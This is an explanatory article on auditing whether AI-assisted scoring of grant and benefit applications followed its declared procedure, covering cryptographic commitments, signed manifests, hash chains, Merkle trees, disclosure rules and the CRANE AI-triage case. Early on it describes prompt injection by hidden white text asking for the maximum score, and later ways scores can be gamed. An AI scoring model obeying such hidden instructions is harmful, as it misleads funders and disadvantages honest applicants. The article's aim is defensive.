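# Checking that an automated assessment followed its declared procedure in public funding and benefits decisions

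## What it means for an automated assessment to follow its declared procedure

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a research grant, a business subsidy or a welfare benefit. An automated assessment is a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about an application that software produces, wholly or in part. Before a scheme opens, the public body usually announces some details of how it will assess applicants, such as the criteria, the pass mark, perhaps the use of an AI model, and the point at which a person takes over. The declared procedure is everything the body said it would use, including the model, the scoring rules, the handling of the input, the thresholds and the human steps. A rejected applicant sees almost none of this. Evidence is needed to establish afterwards that the body used the declared procedure, and the available kinds of evidence differ considerably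 in strength and cost.

Automation is well established in benefits. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, has described several tools at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which administered the claims of some 24 million people in the year to August 2024. The Advances Model, which the department trained on past fraudulent claims, gives a risk score to people who ask for an advance payment of Universal Credit, and staff review the claims that score above a threshold. Another tool scores every recipient of housing benefit, and local authorities receive a list of awards to review. Outsiders know little about how these tools work. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a register of government automation, which in September 2025 covered nine tools for welfare administration. The charity rated six as low in transparency and three as medium.

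Research funders have moved more cautiously, at least officially. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder, plans to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. CRANE, a cyber security research network that UKRI supports, went further. In its June 2026 call for pilot projects, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that the network had used AI to reject half of the proposals before any person saw them. CRANE then promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's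 *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

Whether the network broke its own rules depends on what "initial assessment" meant. It could mean a sift that ends an application, or a first opinion for a reviewer to weigh. The promise of accountable reviewers suggests the second meaning, since a proposal that nobody read had no reviewer to hold to account. But CRANE had not specified a model, a weighting of its seven criteria or a cut-off score, so applicants had nothing to check the assessment against on those points.

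### From submission to decision

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a path for a grant application that works well as a general picture. The applicant uploads a file, often a PDF. Software extracts the text and removes comments, metadata and invisible characters, partly because an applicant can hide instructions to the AI there. For example, white text on a white page might ask for the maximum score. This is known as prompt injection. The AI therefore receives a processed version of the applicant's document, which may be missing a table or a footnote.

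The software then combines general instructions, the rubric and the cleaned application into a prompt, the full text that goes into the model. The rubric contains the criteria, the weight of each criterion in the total score and the instructions for scoring. The model is usually a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its own weights, which are unrelated to those in the rubric and are the billions of numbers that its developers set through training. A supplier can change a model's weights without changing the product name, so the name alone does not identify the model. Most systems also choose among the likely continuations partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a different score on a second run.

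In Bicakci's scheme, the model outputs a score for each criterion, a written justification, and flags for points where it is uncertain or a reviewer should look more closely. If there is a pass mark, ordinary software combines the criterion scores into a total and compares the total with it. Schemes vary most in the human step that follows. A panel may read every application with the scores beside it, or only those above the pass mark. In Bicakci's scheme, the panel makes every final decision and logs its disagreements with the model.

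Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, help to identify these components exactly. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The one Bicakci uses always has 256 bits, whatever the file's size, and changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash. Two people who hold the same hash can be confident that they hold the same file. The holder of a secret key produces a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that file. Neither tool shows that a file's contents make sense, but a public body can use both to fix its procedure in advance. It can publish a hash of the rubric (a commitment) or a signed list of hashes for all the approved components (a reference manifest).

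### Procedural regularity

An automated assessment follows its declared procedure when it has procedural regularity, which *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, defines as deciding every case by the same rules, which the body has announced. A fund that scores everybody with the same unannounced rubric is consistent but doesn't meet this definition. Neither does a fund that announces a rubric, uses it for the first 600 applications and then switches to another.

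Publishing the rules does not show whether the body followed them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a traveller whom security staff pull aside for a search. Even a traveller who knows the selection rule in full can still wonder whether the rule picked them or an official did so on a whim. Releasing the source code is only limited help, because most people cannot read it, and where a system has learned its rule from data, the code reveals the learning method but not the rule. It is also not enough for each person to check their own case, because consistency depends on all the cases together, and people have no reason to complain about a departure that worked in their favour.

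Procedural regularity means only that an assessment followed its declared procedure. Kroll and colleagues stress that this does not make the rules good policy, and it is also distinct from accuracy, fairness and legality. The Advances Model shows how it differs from fairness. According to Counsel, the department's own analyses found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. A model can produce such disparities while running exactly as its designers intended, and perfect consistency would only reproduce them in every batch of claims. On legality, Counsel points to the Social Security Act 1998, which permits the use of computers in benefit decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for how they operate. A tool that followed its specification exactly could therefore still be unlawful if it had hardly any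 human oversight. Conversely, a fund that corrects a bad rubric halfway through a round without announcing the change may reach better decisions, but it has still departed from its procedure.

An earlier online summary by the same team, also titled *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), describes procedural regularity as the basis for investigating whether a system discriminates or complies with the law. However thoroughly an auditor tests the declared model for bias, the results don't apply to last year's decisions if a different model made them.

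### How well language models score grant applications

The difference between following a procedure and scoring well is large enough to measure. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. The applications came from four open calls in 2023, and the team had the original reviewers' and panel members' scores. UKRI kept the material in a closed computing environment without internet access, which ruled out commercial services, so the team used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It chose small and medium ones: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B.

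The researchers built their prompts from the funders' published criteria. They wrote a long and a short version of the instructions and submitted each with five slightly different wordings. Most models therefore scored each application ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek and Qwen, ran slowly and got only the long version. The researchers compared the results with the human scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the applications in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

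The best model, Gemma 3 27B, reached a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score. Human reviewers do not agree much with each other either. The model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another, so it did slightly worse than a typical human reviewer. It did much worse against panel members, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.38 between one panellist and another. Panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which may account for some of their agreement. Thelwall and colleagues also report that, given two applications, the model would pick the one that the reviewers preferred between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

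These figures probably understate what language models can do. The team had only two sections of each application, while the reviewers had all of it, and the models were far from the largest available. The human scores are also an unreliable benchmark, since nobody knows which proposals deserved the money. But even if a funder declared Gemma 3 27B, these prompts and the ten-run average as its procedure, and proved that it had used them on every application, the ranking would still disagree with the reviewers on about four in ten pairs of applications.

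The same data show why substitution, meaning the use of a model, rubric or input other than the declared one, matters. In one of the social science calls, Gemma 3 27B gave the 282 applications a mean score of 4.82 out of 6 with the long instructions and 4.41 with the short ones. The standard deviation under the long instructions, a measure of how far scores spread around their mean, was only 0.29, so switching to the short instructions lowered the mean by more than one standard deviation. Keeping the long instructions but using the smaller Gemma 3 12B lowered the mean to 4.61. With a fixed pass mark of 4.6, for example, either change could alter the outcome for many applicants without their knowledge.

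### Ways to depart from the procedure

Bicakci's list of threats to a grant scheme includes the first four departures below. The last two matter as much in practice.

- The wrong model. A supplier updates its service in the middle of a round, or an operator switches to a cheaper version to clear a backlog.
- The wrong rubric. A draft, or last year's version, stays in the configuration after the body has approved a new one. Small changes to the wording of the prompt belong here as well.
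- An altered input. Text extraction loses a page, or somebody edits the text before it reaches the model. Bicakci's own example favours the applicant: a filtered version leaves out content that would have lowered the score.
- An altered output. Somebody changes a score after the model has produced it and before the system records it.
- Repeated runs with one result kept. Because scores vary from run to run, an operator can repeat an assessment until a convenient number appears. This one is awkward to catch, since the run that survives used the right model, the right rubric and the right input. Averaging ten runs, as Thelwall and colleagues did, is perfectly regular if the body declared it.
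- A skipped human step. The la Caixa Foundation, a Spanish funder that Thelwall and colleagues discuss, uses language models to pick out weak proposals and has people check them before rejection. A scheme that promises such a check can drop it altogether, or keep it as a formality in which a panel signs a list that nobody has read. The complaint against CRANE was of this kind.

Most of these can happen through carelessness as easily as by design. Either way, the applicant receives the same letter and is affected in the same way.

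### An invented example

A hypothetical public fund receives 1,200 applications and sets a pass mark of 60. A model scores each application out of 100 for quality, feasibility and public benefit, and the total is the average of the three scores, weighted according to the rubric. The declared rubric weights quality at 50%, feasibility at 20% and public benefit at 30%. A later draft, which the fund never adopted, weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. One applicant receives the following scores.

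| Criterion | Score | Points under the declared rubric | Points under the draft rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 72 | 36.0 | 28.8 |
| Feasibility | 44 | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| Benefit | 65 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Total | | 64.3 (pass) | 59.4 (fail) |

The model's judgement of the application is the same in both columns. The draft doubles the weight of the applicant's weakest criterion, and that alone turns a pass into a fail. The same change can turn another applicant's fail into a pass. An applicant with 55 for quality, 75 for feasibility and 50 for benefit would fail under the declared rubric with 57.5 but pass under the draft with 62, and would have no reason to question the result.

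The first applicant receives a message containing only a score, 59.4, and the decision, "rejected". They have heard that a draft rubric was in circulation, and they suspect that the fund used it or used a different model from the one it announced. They cannot determine which from the total. A different model that scored the application 66, 42 and 60 would also produce 59.4 under the correct weights. The declared model might also produce 59.4 on an unlucky run, in which case the fund did nothing wrong. If the fund released the three criterion scores and the declared weights, the applicant could recalculate the total, and a mismatch would show that the fund had used the wrong rubric. This check would not detect a wrong model, because its scores would still match the total.

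## Fixing and publishing the procedure before applications are assessed

The applicant who received 59.4 suspects that the fund used its draft rubric. Checking this requires comparing the rubric the fund used with the one it adopted, and the evidence of what it adopted must date from before the round. Without that evidence, a fund could answer a complaint by presenting whichever version gives 59.4 as its declared rubric, and an honest fund could not show that the rubric it hands over is the one it approved months earlier.

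A useful declaration is therefore specific enough for two people to agree on whether an assessment matched it, and it has a date that the public body cannot change later.

### What a declaration has to specify

| Component | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A product name, or "AI tools" | Hashes of the weight files, or a dated version that the supplier has agreed not to alter |
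| Rubric | A list of criteria | The full text, with weights and scoring instructions |
| Prompt | No mention | The exact wording, and the order in which software joins instructions, rubric and application |
| Sampling settings | No mention | The degree of randomness, the number of runs, and the rule for combining them |
| Text extraction | "The submitted PDF" | The software version, what it removes, how it treats tables, and any length limit |
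| Thresholds | "The required quality threshold" | The pass mark, the rounding rule and the treatment of ties |
| Human steps | "Reviewers are accountable" | Who reads which parts of which applications, and before what event |

The model is the hardest part of the procedure to fix in advance. A fund that downloads an open-weight model can hash the files and publish the hash. It should hash the exact copy it runs, because compressed versions of popular models circulate under nearly the same names and can score applications differently. A fund that uses a closed commercial service can't hash the weights, because the supplier doesn't release them. It can instead name a dated version and get a written promise that the version will stay unchanged and available until the last appeal is over, but it has to rely on the supplier to keep that promise.

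Naming the model also leaves much of the procedure unspecified. A funder that adopted the best procedure Thelwall and colleagues tested would have to declare the ten prompts and the averaging as well as the model.

Sampling settings can let an operator influence scores. Software usually makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed, and different seeds can give different scores. An operator who picks the seed can try many and keep one that gives the score they want. The declaration can prevent this by including a rule for setting the seed. For example, the software could calculate each seed from the application's reference number and a number that the fund draws in public after the closing date.

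### Committing to a rubric without revealing it

The simplest way to fix the rubric in advance is to publish all of it. A body that wants to keep it confidential can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like depositing a sealed envelope with a notary and takes five steps.

1. The fund saves the approved rubric as a single file, *R*.
2. Its software generates a random value, *ρ*, 256 bits long, which the fund keeps secret.
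3. The software joins the two and calculates the commitment, *c* = H(*R*, *ρ*), where H is a hash function.
4. Before the call opens, the fund publishes *c*, a string of 64 characters, in a place that it cannot edit afterwards, such as an official gazette.
5. In a dispute, the fund opens the commitment by giving *R* and *ρ* to the appeal body, which recalculates the hash and compares it with the published *c*.

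The commitment is binding, meaning that the fund cannot open it as a different rubric. To do so, it would need two pairs of rubric and random value with the same hash. Even a fund that planned the fraud from the start, and so could vary both pairs, would need roughly 2^128 attempts by trial and error. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take about ten trillion years. This assumes that nobody has found a flaw in the hash function, so a body should choose a current standard hash function.

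The commitment is also hiding, meaning that *c* reveals nothing useful about the rubric. This property depends on the random value *ρ*. Suppose applicants know the fund's standard wording and lack only the three weights, which are multiples of 5% and add up to 100%. There are only 171 possible combinations. If the fund had published the hash of the rubric alone, an applicant could hash all 171 versions in less than a second and see which one matched. With *ρ* included, the applicant would have to try each version with 2^256 possible random values.

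In the invented example, the fund commits to its declared rubric. The applicant appeals, and the fund opens the commitment. The appeal body confirms the hash, applies the weights to the applicant's three criterion scores, and gets 64.3, but the score in the decision letter was 59.4. Submitting the draft instead would not help the fund, because it cannot find a random value that makes the draft match *c*.

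If the arrangements are careless, the fund could publish two commitments, one to each rubric, and later open whichever suits it. To prevent this, it should publish one commitment per call, in one known place, and account for every commitment it has ever published there. The fund could also refuse to open the commitment, or lose *ρ*, which has the same effect. A sealed copy held by an outside body protects against the loss, and the scheme's rules can treat a refusal as a failure to prove which rubric applied. The commitment *c* fixes only what the fund declared and does not show which file the software loaded on the day.

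### The reference manifest and its custody

The signed reference manifest covers all the components, including the rubric, the extraction software and the settings. For confidential items, it should contain commitments rather than bare hashes, which are open to the guessing attack above. In Bicakci's proposed scheme, a processor reports fingerprints of what it loaded, and an outside checker compares them with the manifest. Bicakci notes that the strength of this evidence depends partly on how up to date the manifest is.

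Whether the manifest can be trusted also depends on who holds it. A signature identifies the signer but does not prove when they signed, so a fund that keeps both the manifest and the signing key can write a new manifest in October and date it June. An outside custodian prevents this by receiving the manifest before the call opens and adding its own dated signature. An audit office or a national archive could do this without expertise in AI. The model's supplier is a poor choice because one purpose of the manifest is to expose unannounced changes by the supplier.

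Somebody must also keep the files themselves, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. This is easy for an open-weight model. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has about 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a memory stick.

A fixed procedure can still change lawfully. Suppose the fund discovers, after scoring 600 of its 1,200 applications, that its prompt makes the model penalise proposals without diagrams. It can issue version 2 of the manifest, which includes the hash of version 1, the reason for the change, the name of the person who approved it and the time it takes effect. The hash prevents anyone from later swapping version 1 for another version. The fund then has to choose between finishing the round under version 1 and rescoring the first 600 applications under version 2. If it uses the new prompt only for the remaining applications, half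 the applicants will have been assessed with a different prompt from the other half, however well it has documented the change.

Routine security updates complicate this because they change the software's hash even though they aren't meant to change scores. A sensible approach is to rescore a fixed sample of old applications on the updated system and approve the new version only if the results match.

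### Whether applicants should see the rubric

A commitment lets a body keep its rubric secret, but whether it should is disputed. Bicakci argues that the model and the scoring rules should stay at least partly hidden from applicants. The concern is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. An applicant with the model, the prompt and the rubric could run the assessment themselves, rewrite the weakest passage and repeat until the score stopped rising. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make this easier. According to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, they can use funding criteria and past winning bids to write, review and improve proposals.

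Writing for the criteria can improve a project. An applicant who adds a realistic timetable because deliverability earns points probably has a better project for it. Writing for the criteria does harm when it adds features that raise the score without improving the research. Bicakci cites work by Sandström and Thelwall which found that language models' scores had systematic biases related to a proposal's framing, its length and signals about the applicant's institution. A skilful applicant could exploit all of these biases.

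Rejected applicants would also want to challenge these same features, but secrecy prevents them. An applicant at a little-known university cannot object to an instruction that favours famous ones without knowing it exists. Bicakci accepts that public funding decisions must be open to explanation and challenge, and gives the checking role to an auditor or appeal board that can act for an aggrieved applicant. But that check establishes only which rubric the fund used, not whether the rubric was defensible.

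A commitment to a secret rubric does not let applicants challenge its rules. Suppose the rubric deducts ten points for any break in an applicant's publication record. This would count against people who had taken parental leave, and a court might well find it discriminatory. The fund could commit to this rubric, apply it to all 1,200 applications and open it to an auditor, who would confirm that every hash matched. The applicants could then prove that they had been treated consistently, but they would have no opportunity to argue that the rule was unlawful.

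Opening the commitment to everyone after the round helps a good deal, because applicants can then read the rules and object, and nobody can game a round that has closed. But the fund then has to revise its rubric before the next round or accept that everybody knows it, and objections may arrive after the money has been paid out. This is harder to do for benefits, because a tool that scores claims for fraud runs every day, so there is no end of a round at which to open the commitment.

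It seems better to publish some parts of the procedure and withhold others than to publish or withhold all of it. People need the criteria, the weights, the pass mark and any rule that counts for or against an applicant in order to contest a decision, and a body can publish these at modest risk. CRANE, for example, listed its assessment criteria in its call document. The exact prompt wording and the choice of model are more useful to somebody who wants to run the scorer themselves, so a body has better reason to publish only a commitment to them. This division is imperfect because the prompt can contain an objectionable instruction, so an appeal body should be able to read the prompt whether or not the applicant has a right to see it. Secrecy also achieves less than it appears to, because an applicant with the published criteria and any good language model can build a rough imitation of the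 scorer.

### Disclosure duties in four countries

Several governments require public bodies to disclose their automated tools. These disclosures mostly cover a tool's existence and purpose, which is far too little information for anyone to check whether an individual assessment followed the declared procedure.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool in a public register. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, and it also applies to some arm's-length bodies. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The template has a field for the model's version, but departments don't have to supply a hash or the full prompt. Departments were slow to use it. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register had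 contained only 33 records that January.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to fixing the procedure in advance. Before a federal department puts a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire about the system's risks. It must publish the results and update them when the system's functions or scope change. The directive covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. As first issued, it also required departments to obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary components they used. A later check needs this kind of archive, but it is difficult to arrange for a language model that stays on the supplier's servers.

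New Zealand has a narrower rule for benefits, the Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Standard*, revised in 2026. The ministry automates decisions such as renewing Jobseeker Support when the claimant meets all the criteria. For each type of automated decision, it must publish how automation produces the decision, what part people play and who is accountable. If fraud prevention or a legal restriction rules out a full explanation, the ministry must explain as much as it can and state what it has withheld and why. This is a reasonable way to handle secrecy in benefits decisions, because claimants at least learn that a hidden rule exists.

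The standard has two gaps here. The ministry must publish "as soon as reasonably practicable" after it has assessed and approved a use, so publication need not come before the first decision. The standard also applies only to decisions made without substantial human involvement. A risk score that staff consult before deciding would probably fall outside it, even if they nearly always followed the score.

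Australia provides the best evidence on compliance. Its Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish the rules and procedures they use in decisions about the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and published the results in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. All 23 had published the general information the Act requires. But according to a law firm's summary, Holding Redlich's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* (2026), only 17% disclosed there that they used automation. Another 39% referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and 43% did not mention it. None had published a policy or guidelines on automation.

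Some of the 83% may have had nothing to disclose, because the commissioner chose agencies with authority to automate decisions and some may not have used it. But a member of the public cannot tell an agency that has no such system from one that has failed to mention it. According to Holding Redlich, from 10 December 2026 organisations under the Privacy Act will also have to state in their privacy policies whether they use software to make, or largely determine, decisions with serious consequences for people. They will have to list the kinds of decision and personal information involved, but not the model or its version.

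A public register is also weaker evidence if the agency can edit its entry, because the page an applicant reads in November may differ from the one that was online in June. Keeping dated copies in an archive would solve this cheaply.

### The CRANE call

On 15 June 2026 CRANE, the UKRI-supported cyber security network, opened a call to distribute about £580,000 in awards of up to £50,000. The call document set out a conventional process. The network would recruit a college of reviewers from its members, and after their review an award panel would rank the applications and identify any that were not fundable. Reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, including research quality, deliverability and value for money.

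The document's short section on AI allowed its use in "initial assessment". The network's other public descriptions of the call differed. In slides for a June briefing, CRANE (2026) told researchers that, subject to institutional limitations, it might use AI tools in "our evaluation", which could cover any stage. The call's web page, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, did not mention AI in assessment, so its readers had to find this in the attached document.

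Proposals were due on 31 July and results on 11 September, leaving six weeks for the review. On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals unread, to the dismay of academics. On 5 October, it reported that after the backlash the network would review all the applications again, including those that had passed the AI "triage".

The better view is that CRANE departed from its published procedure. The call document said that the panel would identify unfundable applications, and that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against the criteria. For half of the applicants, a tool did both. CRANE could argue that the document allowed AI in "initial assessment", that a triage is an initial assessment, and that the panel still made the final ranking, if only of the remaining proposals. But that permission is too vague to override the document's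 more specific promises.

UKRI's general rules lead to the same conclusion, though they may not have bound the network. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, reviewers and panellists may use generative AI only to polish the language of their reviews, and must not enter any part of an application into it. That policy regulates individual assessors and covers UKRI's own funding opportunities, but CRANE ran its own call with a grant from one of UKRI's councils, and promised only to follow norms "broadly consistent" with that council's practice.

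Announcing in June that an AI tool would score every proposal and that the lower half would go no further would have prevented the dispute over the rules. Researchers could then have objected before they wrote anything, or decided not to apply. They would have had good grounds to object. Thelwall and colleagues, whose study appeared four days before the news broke, suggest that language models might help to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, which is a much smaller group than half. If a tool's scores matched average reviewer scores as closely as their best model's did (a rank correlation of 0.26), and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, cutting the lower half would remove about 41% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in the top half, compared with 50% if half of all proposals were cut at random. Nobody has published a comparable figure for CRANE's tool,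 which may have done better or worse.

Other funders have a person review the tool's suggestions before an application is rejected. The "la Caixa" Foundation's algorithm, as Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe it, only suggests removals to a human overseer. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), the Innovation and Research Caucus' advice to UKRI, had found AI useful for administrative work such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but advised against using it for peer review or final funding decisions. A pre-screening tool that rejects an application on its own is making a final funding decision, so this advice applies to it too.

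UKRI announced reforms in the same month as the CRANE results. It wants to halve grant processing times by 2031, and from October 2026 it is introducing eight measures to speed up assessment and cope with AI-written applications. It will test an initial sift in which its own staff, rather than AI, can reject applications. It will first try AI-assisted assessment on past applications, where a bad score cannot affect anyone's funding. UKRI had already funded similar research. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project worth about £200,000 that tests language models on funded and unfunded UKRI applications, with the triage of weak proposals as one of four roles. CRANE therefore used AI triage in a live competition while UKRI, its funder, was still preparing to test whether the method worked.

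Two of the other measures make clear declarations more important. UKRI will let its programme directors choose different assessment approaches for different calls, and it will try out weighted criteria. Applicants will have to consult each funding opportunity's page to learn how UKRI will assess them, so the weights need to appear there before the call opens. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, quotes a warning from the page for a new policy fellowship: if UKRI receives more applications than it can assess, it "may start to limit numbers". Like CRANE's "may use AI tools", this gives applicants notice but lets the funder settle the procedure after it has seen who applied. To be checkable, the warning would need to state how many applications trigger the limit and how UKRI would then choose among them.

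## Keeping a record of each assessment that cannot be quietly changed

To decide the appeal, the appeal body has to know which rubric the software loaded on the day it scored the applicant. This information comes from the assessment record, the stored evidence of one assessment, because the published commitment does not include it. Many organisations hold most of the facts but cannot easily piece them together. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model version, prompt and settings were live at the time and who had approved them. In many current systems, it would have to search configuration files, deployment logs and email threads.

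### What the record contains

A record is good enough if a stranger can use it years later to reconstruct the assessment without help from anyone involved. The table below shows such a record for the applicant who scored 59.4, with hashes shortened to four characters. The hashed documents, such as the application, stay in the case file.

| Field | Entry for this applicant | What a stranger can check |
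|---|---|---|
| Case number | 417, issued at submission | Whose assessment this is |
| Run number | 1 | Whether the fund repeated the assessment |
| Submitted file | 5d0e… | That the fund received the file the applicant sent |
| Text given to the model | a83b…, extraction software 2.3 | What the software removed |
| Model | 71c2…, as in the manifest | That the declared model ran |
| Rubric | 9c41…, but the published commitment is 3fa0… | Which scoring rules applied |
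| Full prompt | e6f7… | The exact wording |
| Sampling settings | Randomness 0.7, seed 88213 | That the seed followed the declared rule |
| Model output | Quality 72, feasibility 44, benefit 65 | The model's own judgement |
| Calculation | Weights 40/40/20, total 59.4, pass mark 60 | The arithmetic |
| Time | 14 July, 10:32 | Which version of the manifest was in force |
| Human steps | Officer B opened the case on 2 September, changed nothing and confirmed the rejection | Whether the promised human check took place |

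The applicant can find the answer in the rubric line. For each assessment, the software recalculates the commitment from the rubric file it has loaded and the fund's secret random value. The result should equal the published commitment, but here it does not. The model line matches the manifest, so the fund ran the declared model with the wrong rubric.

The record needs separate hashes for the submitted file and the cleaned text, because with only a hash of the cleaned text, nobody could show that the extraction software had dropped a page. Bicakci includes both hashes in the signed evidence for each assessment.

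The record should cover human decisions in as much detail as the model's. The checklist in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers who created a document, who changed it and what they changed, who viewed it where privacy matters, and who made the final decision, all with dates and times. The record should also identify the legal authority of the person deciding and preserve their reasoning wherever they used discretion. Staff may edit the applicant's explanation for clarity, but they should not be able to edit the audit trail. Agencies don't have to follow the checklist.

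An override should therefore leave the original score in place. If Officer B had raised the feasibility score from 44 to 50, the total under the draft weights would have gone from 59.4 to 61.8, and the applicant would have passed. A record containing only the 50 would make the officer's judgement look like the model's. The software should add a new entry with both scores, the officer's name, the time and the reason. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, applies the same rule to all corrections, so people add to the log and never edit it.

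Some of the most useful entries concern the system as a whole rather than a single case. Ojewale and colleagues want the log to include changes to the system, along with the approvals and waivers behind them, each with a named person, a reason and a scope. In the example, such an entry might read "3 July, 16:10: Officer D loaded rubric 9c41…, no approval attached". This would explain how the draft came into use and show that the problem affected every application scored after that time, whether or not the applicant complained.

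### Linking the records in a hash chain

Someone at the fund could respond to the complaint by editing the record. They could change the rubric line to 3fa0…, the weights to 50/20/30, and the model's scores to 66, 42 and 60. The total would still be 59.4 under the declared weights, and the assessment would appear to have followed the declared procedure.

A hash chain makes this kind of edit detectable. The software gives each record a hash that also depends on the record before it:

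*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *record*ᵢ)

Here *h*₀ is a fixed starting value and H is the hash function. The hash *h*₁ therefore depends on record 1, *h*₂ on records 1 and 2, and *h*₁₂₀₀ on every record in the round. An edit to record 417 changes *h*₄₁₇ and every hash after it. A checker recalculates the chain from the start and finds the first hash that no longer matches. Ojewale and colleagues have released a small open-source library that does this. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different sequences of records cannot end in the same final hash unless somebody breaks the hash function.

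But an editor with full control of the log can recalculate the chain too. After changing record 417, they would have to replace 784 hashes, which takes a computer a few milliseconds at most. The new chain would be internally consistent, so only someone who had kept the old *h*₁₂₀₀ could tell that anything had changed.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A chain is also awkward for a single applicant to check. To confirm that record 417 belongs to a chain ending in *h*₁₂₀₀, they would need all 783 later records, which are other people's assessments. The fund could avoid exposing those by chaining hashes of the records instead of the records themselves, and the applicant would then need about 25 kilobytes of hashes. That is manageable for a grant round, but an applicant to a benefits agency with 24 million records could need as much as 768 megabytes.

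A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes. The software hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With four records, it works like this:

1. The software calculates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the hashes of records 1 to 4.
2. It calculates *e* = H(*a*, *b*) and *f* = H(*c*, *d*).
3. It calculates the root, H(*e*, *f*).

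The owner of record 3 can check that the record is in the tree with just two extra hashes, *d* and *e*, which are called an inclusion proof. They hash their own record to get *c*, combine it with *d* to get *f*, combine *e* with *f*, and compare the result with the root. The extra hashes reveal nothing useful about the other records as long as nobody can guess those records' contents.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Ten levels cover 1,024 records and eleven cover 2,048. A round with 1,200 records therefore needs at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes at 32 bytes each, which would fit in a square barcode on the decision letter. The proof for 24 million records would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this kind for the actions of AI agents and measured proofs of 448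 bytes at 10,000 entries, matching the expected 14 hashes.

### Timestamps and a root outside the agency

The root has the same weakness as the end of a chain. Zhang acknowledges that a person with full control of the computer could alter the stored records and rebuild the whole tree. The fund therefore has to keep the root where the fund itself cannot change it.

A trusted timestamp does part of this. The fund sends the root to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. The service never sees the records. Under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic signatures and related services, courts presume that a timestamp from an officially approved provider is correct, so anyone who disputes it must produce evidence. Racioppi proposes using these timestamps for regular checkpoints of the log.

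A timestamp proves that a root existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. The fund could build two trees on the same evening, one with the real record 417 and one with an edited version, have both timestamped, and wait to see whether anyone complained. To prevent this, it should lodge each root with an outside body that accepts only one per day. The audit office that holds the reference manifest could fill this role. It could also ask for a consistency proof, a similarly short list of hashes showing that today's tree contains yesterday's records unchanged and only adds new ones. If the fund also prints the final root on every decision letter, the 1,200 applicants can compare theirs, and the fund would risk discovery if it showed different histories to different people.

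The fund can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last lodged a root. Racioppi recognises this gap and suggests shorter intervals or a second signature from somebody else. How much the gap matters depends on the motive for tampering. A cover-up usually begins after a complaint, months after the assessment, so daily roots are frequent enough to expose it. An officer who wants to help a friend's application can act within minutes, so a scheme where favouritism is a concern should lodge roots much more often.

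### When an entry counts as stored

A log entry can also be lost by accident. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the new data in memory before writing it to disk. If the power fails in between, the entry is lost, even though the program has already reported success and the fund may have sent out the score.

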